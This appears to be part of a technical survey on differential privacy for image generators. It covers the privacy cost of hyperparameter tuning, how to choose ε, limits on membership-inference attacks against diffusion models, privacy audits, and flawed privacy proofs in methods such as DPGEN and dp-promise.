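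Choosing ε to get good images gives the weakest protection to people in small or varied collections, because those collections need the largest ε. Scans of patients with a rare disease are a likely example, and they are especially sensitive.

Setting a ceiling on ε in advance would prevent this. The developer could look for a smaller ε, but would publish nothing if the images were unusable even at the ceiling.

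Searching for a value of ε by comparing trained models uses private data. Suppose a developer trains a model at each of the six values in the CelebA table, compares the results and publishes only the model with ε = 1. The choice depended on all six models, so the published model no longer has a guarantee of ε = 1. Adding the six values gives a total ε of 18.7. Calculating each FID from the real faces without adding noise leaks further information, which this total doesn't include.

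### The privacy cost of tuning

The same problem affects every other setting that a developer tunes on private data, such as the learning rate, the clipping norm or the number of steps. Ten trial runs at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10 by the simplest accounting.

Image papers usually don't count the privacy loss from tuning. Gong and colleagues say this is true of existing methods and of their own benchmark, where they tried to limit the problem by keeping the default settings from the published code. *Don't Generate Me* (2021), which introduced DP-Sinkhorn, reports searches over σ and other settings on two datasets, all at ε = 10. *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2021) acknowledges that tuning is not private, yet tunes the competing methods at ε = 1. It uses default settings for its own method, so the uncounted tuning does not favour that method.

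DP-MEPF shows that some tuning can add very little privacy loss. Its images often got worse late in training when ε was small, so its developers had to choose when to stop. They computed the average and spread of the real images' Inception features once and added noise to both. They then compared each snapshot of the generator with this noisy summary. Under the post-processing rule, these comparisons add no further privacy loss.

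| FID | Best snapshot, chosen without privacy | Snapshot chosen privately | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA 64×64, ε = 1 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| CelebA 64×64, ε = 0.2 | 27.0 | 27.7 | 45.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 198.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 267.7 |

The summary used ten times as much noise as the training objective. Under Rényi accounting, the privacy loss with Gaussian noise is proportional to 1/σ², so the summary added only one or two percent to the total. It was still accurate enough to pick nearly the best snapshot each time.

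Methods that train from a noisy summary also let a developer try any number of learning rates or network designs on the same summary without further privacy loss, as long as comparing them doesn't use the private images again. With DP-SGD, every new run uses those images again and adds to the privacy loss.

### Private selection and public substitutes

Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed in 2021 how to reduce the privacy loss from repeated runs. Their method extends earlier work by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar. The developer draws the number of runs at random, tries a randomly chosen setting in each, and publishes only the best result. The score used to choose that result must also be private.

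An example shows why the number of runs should be random. Suppose a run produces poor images with probability 0.1 without a certain photograph and 0.2 with it. The best of three runs is poor only if all three are, which has probability 0.001 without the photograph and 0.008 with it. Choosing the best of three therefore turns a twofold difference into an eightfold one, and more runs would increase it further. If the number of runs instead follows a geometric distribution with an average of three, there is a one-third chance of only one run, and the ratio between the two probabilities of a poor result is about 2.2.

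When δ = 0 and each run satisfies ε, the total privacy loss for this geometric version is at most 3ε, however many runs the developer expects to make. This is much lower than the 10ε or 100ε that comes from adding up ten or a hundred runs, but a paper that reported only ε after such a search would still understate the loss by up to a factor of three.

A developer can avoid spending privacy budget on tuning by using public images. This works best for settings that carry over between datasets. *How to DP-fy ML* suggests that σ carries over fairly well because it measures noise relative to the clipping norm, whereas the best clipping norm depends on the data and the network. Schwabedal and colleagues explained that with the Adam optimizer, the clipping norm hardly matters as long as it is small, which leaves one fewer setting to tune.

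Some teams create public data by setting aside part of a dataset. The dp-GAN paper treats 2% of its MNIST and CelebA images as public and uses them to prepare the model for private training. In practice, the people in those images would have to agree to give up their privacy protection.

Tuning on synthetic images also causes no further privacy loss once a private generator exists. It suits choices about how to use the images, such as which classifier to train, though DPImageBench found that it sometimes selects a much worse classifier. It can't show whether the generator itself needed different settings.

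### Guidance from outside machine learning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, published in 2025 as SP 800-226, do not prescribe one value of ε for every use. They arrange the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of protection at the top. The lower levels include correct algorithms, security and how an organisation collects its data, since a small ε is little help if someone steals the original images.

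Justin Hsu and colleagues proposed an economic method in 2014. Let E be the expected cost to a person, such as a higher insurance premium, if the person stays out of the dataset. With δ = 0, taking part can raise this to at most e^ε·E. Fair compensation is therefore at most

(e^ε − 1)·E.

The total cost of N participants must fit the study's budget, which sets an upper limit on ε. The accuracy the study needs sets a lower limit. If no ε satisfies both, the study isn't feasible with that many participants.

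For example, if E is $10, the compensation per person is about $1 at ε = 0.1, $17 at ε = 1 and $220,000 at ε = 10. For 60,000 people, the totals are about $63,000, $1 million and $13 billion. The last figure is an upper bound far above any likely harm, so the method gives no useful price at ε = 10. The main difficulty is estimating E, especially for images, where the harm may be embarrassment rather than financial loss. A developer would also need a reliable curve of image quality against ε, which is hard to get without using the private data.

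Organisations that publish statistics have used a wide range of values for ε. The US Census Bureau used a total ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, of which 17.14 was for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing. Google used 2.64 per user per day for its reports on movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Apple has published a value of 4 for its daily statistics on emoji use.

None of these systems publishes images, and their values aren't directly comparable. Google's figure covers one day, so adding up the daily values gives about 79 for a month. Apple adds noise on each phone before collecting any data, so users don't have to trust the company with their raw data, but the noise does more damage. *How to DP-fy Your Data* estimates that a system that adds noise on each device needs about n² users to match the signal-to-noise ratio that central noise achieves with n.

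### What has to accompany an ε

Differences in definition, such as the choice of δ, can matter as much as differences in ε. Gong and colleagues found that many earlier papers set δ to 10⁻⁵ regardless of dataset size. For the benchmark's 269,538 Camelyon training images, that δ would allow a program to publish an average of 2.7 images outright. The benchmark's rule gives a δ of about 3×10⁻⁷. Under Abadi and colleagues' theorem, keeping the same ε with this smaller δ requires about 14% more noise.

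The unit of protection can make a much larger difference. *How to DP-fy Your Data* argues that protecting single examples has limited meaning in most real applications, and favours protecting people or even whole organisations. A developer can protect people by keeping at most b images per person and training with a per-image ε that is b times smaller. For CelebA, with about 20 photographs per person, a guarantee of ε = 10 per person would require ε = 0.5 per photograph, and δ would have to shrink as well. With newer accounting methods for DP-SGD, developers can add less noise than this simple rule requires. The guide reports the median number of images per person as a suggested value for b.

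The value of ε can also depend on the neighbouring relation. If a training run satisfies ε = 1 per image under add-or-remove-one, the general rules guarantee only ε = 2 for the same model under replace-one, and ε = 20 for a person with 20 photographs, with a larger δ in both cases. For DP-MERF, DP-NTK and DP-Kernel, however, the same noise gives the same ε under add-or-remove-one and replace-one.

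Even with all of these fixed, ε can change with the accountant used to calculate it. *How to DP-fy ML* gives the example of a million records, batches of 5,000 and σ = 1. After one pass through the data, an accountant based on Rényi differential privacy gives ε = 1.2 and a newer one gives 0.59. After 100 passes, the two values are nearly the same, at 4.95 and 4.62.

A mismatch between the accounting and the actual training can make a guarantee look stronger than it is, whereas the differences above only make it look weaker. Most accounting methods assume that each image enters each batch independently at random, but many programs shuffle the images and go through them in order. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data*, the real ε can then be up to four times the stated one, especially in short runs with little noise. A model reported at ε = 3 could have an ε as high as 12, which would move it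 from the guide's middle tier to its weakest.

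## What protection remains when the images stay sharp

Private generators usually need public images, an ε near 10 or both to produce sharp colour photographs. One way to judge how much protection such an ε gives is to ask how well an attacker could tell whether a particular photograph was in the training data. This attack, called membership inference, can do harm by itself. If a generator was trained on scans of cancer patients, for instance, knowing that someone's scan was used reveals their diagnosis.

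At ε = 10, the guarantee does not rule out a fairly successful attack, but the attacks that researchers have tried on private diffusion models did little better than guessing. A better attack might still succeed. The guarantee also depends on a correct proof, and at least two methods that reported unusually good images had faulty proofs.

### How ε limits an attacker

Suppose an attacker examines a trained generator and answers yes or no to the question of whether it learned from a certain photograph. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability of a yes if the photograph was used, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability of a yes if it wasn't. Let S in the definition of differential privacy be the set of generators that would lead to a yes. The definition then gives

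TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

This limit applies to any attack, even if the attacker knows every other training image. By the post-processing rule, it also applies to an attacker who sees only generated images.

The false-positive rate (FPR) matters because an attacker who always answers yes has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 100%. At an FPR of 1%, the formula limits the TPR to about 1.2% at ε = 0.2 and 2.7% at ε = 1. The limit reaches 100% at ε = 4.6, so at ε = 10 the formula rules out almost nothing.

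Gaussian noise gives more protection than this formula suggests. In the simplest case, the attacker sees a single number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The curve is centred on 0 if the photograph wasn't used and on μ if it was. To keep the FPR at 1%, the attacker answers yes only when the number is above 2.33, so

TPR = Φ(μ − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The separation μ is related to ε and δ by

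δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 2 and ε = 10, the right-hand side is about 0.000032 − 0.000022 = 0.00001. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ therefore has a separation of about 2, which limits the TPR to 37%. This limit is lower than the one that pair alone would give, because the same noise also satisfies many other pairs of ε and δ. For example, it satisfies ε = 2 with δ = 0.33, which by itself limits the TPR to 41%.

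The next table gives these limits for δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column shows the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that an attack scores a random training image higher than a random one not used in training, and it is 50% for guessing.

| ε | TPR limit, simple formula | μ | TPR limit, Gaussian | AUC limit, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.06 | 1.2% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27 | 2.0% | 58% |
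| 5 | none | 1.12 | 11% | 79% |
| 10 | none | 2.00 | 37% | 92% |

An attack that reached the limit at ε = 10 would be a serious threat. If half of the photographs it tested had been used in training, it would be correct 97% of the time when it identified a photograph as training data. At ε = 1, the figure would be 66%.

DP-SGD is more complicated than a single Gaussian mechanism because it takes many steps on random batches. *dp-promise* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation μ = q·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) for long runs, where q is the sampling probability and T is the number of steps. For the MNIST model that Dockhorn and colleagues trained at ε = 10, this gives a μ of about 1.9 and a TPR limit of 33%, close to the value in the table.

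### Attacks on ordinary and private diffusion models

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, developed an attack based on what a perfect denoiser would do with a finite training set. Such a denoiser would return an average of the training images, weighted toward those closest to its input. This average is almost identical to the input when the attacker submits an isolated training image, but usually farther from it for other images.

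Distance alone can mislead the attacker. If the training data are just the numbers −1 and 1 and the attacker tests 0, the average is also 0, so the distance is 0 even though 0 was not in the data. The attack therefore also estimates how widely the nearby training examples are spread, by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes.

The attacker needs to choose the denoiser's inputs and see its outputs, but doesn't need the weights. Do and Alabi also allow the attacker some images known to be in or out of the training set, to tune the attack. With 31 queries per image, it achieved the following results on models trained without privacy noise:

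| Training data | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8% | 91.9% |
| STL10-U (varied photographs) | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| CelebA | 18.8% | 86.3% |
| ImageNet | 15.3% | 92.7% |

The STL10-U model had only 10,000 training images. The ImageNet result may be too high, because the images not used in training came from ImageNetV2, a separately collected test set. The attack may have detected differences between the collections as well as signs that an image was used in training.

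When Do and Alabi trained models with DP-SGD, the AUC of every attack they tested fell to between 48% and 53% at every privacy budget, close to random guessing. At ε = 10, the Gaussian limit would allow an AUC of 92%, about what their attack reached on the unprotected ImageNet model.

This gap is the main evidence that a large ε can protect well in practice. It is also reasonable to expect, because the guarantee has to hold for the most exposed image and against an attacker who knows all the others and sees every noisy update, while a real attacker usually knows much less.

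A few images can still be exposed when the AUC is near 50%, because the AUC averages over all images. Do and Alabi prefer the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because it shows whether an attacker can make confident claims about individual images.

### Copies of training images

A large ε can give stronger protection against copying than against membership inference, because a model is very unlikely to produce a near-copy of a distinctive photograph it has never seen. If that probability is one in a billion, training with the photograph at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ can raise it to at most about 32 in a million. This bound is the original probability multiplied by e^ε, which is about 22,000, plus δ.

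The argument is weaker for simple images. A generator may draw a digit 1 that closely matches a particular image even if it never trained on that image, so the starting probability of a close match isn't small.

Duplicates also weaken the privacy guarantee. If a photograph appears three times in the training data, a guarantee of ε = 10 per image becomes ε = 30 for the three copies together, and e^30 is about ten trillion. Developers should therefore remove duplicates even when training with differential privacy.

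### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can show that a model leaks, but it can't show that no better attack exists. Rearranging the limit on the true-positive rate gives

ε ≥ log( (TPR − δ) / FPR ).

An attack's success gives a lower bound on the model's true ε. For the unprotected STL10-U model, a TPR of 98% at an FPR of 1% shows only that ε is at least 4.6, even though the attack identified almost every training image and the model has no privacy guarantee. An attack that does no better than guessing gives a lower bound of zero, which is consistent with an ε of 0.2, 10 or 1,000.

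Attacks also improve. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier method in Do and Alabi's comparison had a true positive rate of 17%, a third of their own attack's rate. Anyone who judged the model's safety by the older attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

A privacy audit makes such tests more systematic. The auditor trains many models with and without a chosen example, runs an attack on each, and calculates a lower bound on ε that allows for chance. The number of models limits how high this bound can be. With 1,000 models of each kind and an attack that never makes a mistake, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 5.6. Confirming a true ε of 10 would take about 81,000 models of each kind.

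Auditors can save computation by planting many test examples, called canaries, in a single training run. But *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, warns that single-run audits may underestimate leakage from diffusion models that leak relatively little. Private models would normally be in this group.

*Picture the Epsilon* (2026) tests audit methods on cases where the exact ε is known and shows how far their lower bounds fall below it. It also finds that putting a distance measured on a finite sample into a formula meant for the whole distribution does not give a valid bound. An audit's result can count as evidence of a violation only if the audit accounts for sampling error.

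### When the program differs from the proof

Audits are more informative when they find too much leakage. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) audited four published methods, including the image generators DP-FETA and PrivImage. In the settings tested, all four leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. Earlier audits had mostly found no violations, but the team says those audits tested a slightly different calculation.

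The usual proof covers the noisy sum of the gradients. The program then divides that sum by the batch size, or by the expected batch size, which depends on the number of training images. If adding an image changes this divisor, it also changes the scale of the noise, and the proof doesn't account for that.

With 100 training images, removing one changes the expected batch size by 1%. An attacker who knows the other images and sees the noise on a million weights can estimate the scale of that noise to within about 0.07%, so the change is easy to detect. With 60,000 images, the change is only 0.0017%, which is too small to detect in one training step for a network the size of DPDM's, although small differences could add up over thousands of steps.

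The corrected analysis sometimes gives a much weaker guarantee. Under the usual analysis, an attack that identifies half of the training examples must also wrongly flag more than 40% of the unused ones. The corrected analysis lowers this minimum to less than 20%.

The audits used small datasets because precise audits of large ones need too much computing, so the results don't show that the published CelebA or Camelyon models leak this much. Dividing by a number fixed in advance, regardless of dataset size, would avoid the problem because the post-processing rule would then cover the division.

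### Random answers from a private list

*DPGEN* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reported much sharper faces than those from earlier private generators. On CelebA at 64×64 pixels and ε = 10, its method had an FID of 55.9, compared with 50.7 without privacy and 305.9 for the best earlier method in the paper's main comparison. The paper claimed a guarantee with δ = 0, which is stricter than the usual kind.

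DPGEN adds noise to each training image and trains a network to point from the noisy copy back towards a clean image. The added noise helps training and isn't meant to provide privacy. For privacy, the method sometimes replaces the correct clean image with another from a list of k candidates. It keeps the correct one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. This is a standard technique called randomized response. With k = 10, as in the experiments with faces, the network trains towards the correct image 94% of the time at ε = 5 and 99.96% of the time at ε = 10.

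Randomized response works for a yes-or-no survey because everyone can give either answer, whatever the truth is. In DPGEN, the possible answers are themselves private training images, and Dockhorn and colleagues proved that this breaks the privacy guarantee. If two datasets differ only in their first photograph, the randomized answers from the first dataset have some chance of including its first photograph, while those from the second have none, because that photograph isn't on the list of possible answers. Differential privacy with a finite ε doesn't allow an outcome to be possible under one dataset and have zero probability under the other.

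This also explains how the images could remain sharp, because even a wrong answer from the method points the network towards a real, sharp private photograph.

Dockhorn and colleagues found two more errors. The proof ignores how the choice of candidates depends on the private images, and it doesn't count the noisy private images that the network receives as input. They confirmed that the released code selects answers from the private training data. A list of images fixed in advance would solve the first problem, but making one that suits a private collection is hard, so they concluded that the method would need fundamental changes. Wang, Pang and colleagues later left DPGEN out of their comparisons because of this analysis.

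### Diffusion noise in place of privacy noise

Their own method, dp-promise, has also been disputed. Diffusion training already adds noise to the images, so adding privacy noise as well might be wasteful. The method therefore trains first on only heavily corrupted images, using ordinary gradients without clipping or privacy noise, and then on the less corrupted images with DP-SGD.

The proof for the first phase treats each corrupted image as the output of a Gaussian mechanism. If α is the share of the image's variance that remains, the corrupted image is

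√α · image + √(1 − α) · noise.

For a 32×32 colour image with α = 0.0004, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a separation μ of about 2.2, before they account for the random choice of batches. They then apply the post-processing rule to the rest of the first phase.

Gong and colleagues argue that this last step is wrong, because training also uses the noise as the correct answer for the network to predict. Someone who knows the corrupted image, the noise and α can recover the original exactly. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5 and the noise is 1.3, the corrupted pixel is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.9998 × 1.3 = 1.30974. Subtracting the noise term leaves 0.01, and dividing by 0.02 gives 0.5.

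Training isn't post-processing of the corrupted image alone, so the proof fails. This objection is weaker than the one against DPGEN because it doesn't show that an attacker, who never sees the noise used in training, could recover images from the finished weights. A different proof might still give some guarantee, but without one, the stated ε has no support.

Wang and colleagues address a similar risk in dp-promise by leaving class labels out of the first phase, because gradients without privacy noise could carry label information into the model. The same concern applies to the noise the network learns to predict.

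The disputed first phase may not have contributed much to the image quality. In a test at ε = 10, including it improved the FID from 2.5 to 2.3 on MNIST and from 6.8 to 6.5 on FashionMNIST. Most of the quality must have come from public pretraining and DP-SGD, which the objection doesn't affect. On CelebA faces at 64×64 pixels, dp-promise had an FID of 25.3, compared with 46.5 for a pretrained DPDM, but that comparison doesn't isolate the first phase's effect.

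### Image quality is poor evidence of privacy

A generator can produce blurry or broken images without being private. Chen and colleagues ran four earlier methods on greyscale CelebA faces at ε = 10,000, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless. The FIDs were between 327 and 436, and the samples had no recognizable facial structure. The methods failed because of their designs and training, so the poor image quality gave no privacy in return. DPGAN's digits were also blurry, even though it added far too little noise for the stated ε.

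Sharp images don't prove that a generator leaks private data. Private Evolution produced good CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.67 because its generator had already learned from public photographs.

The privacy proof is better evidence of protection than the images are. In DPGEN, dp-promise and DPGAN, the training used private information in ways that the proof didn't cover. A reviewer can look for this problem by following the private images through the program and checking that the privacy accounting includes every use. If a new method reports a small ε and almost no loss of quality without public data, reviewers should do this check before comparing FIDs.
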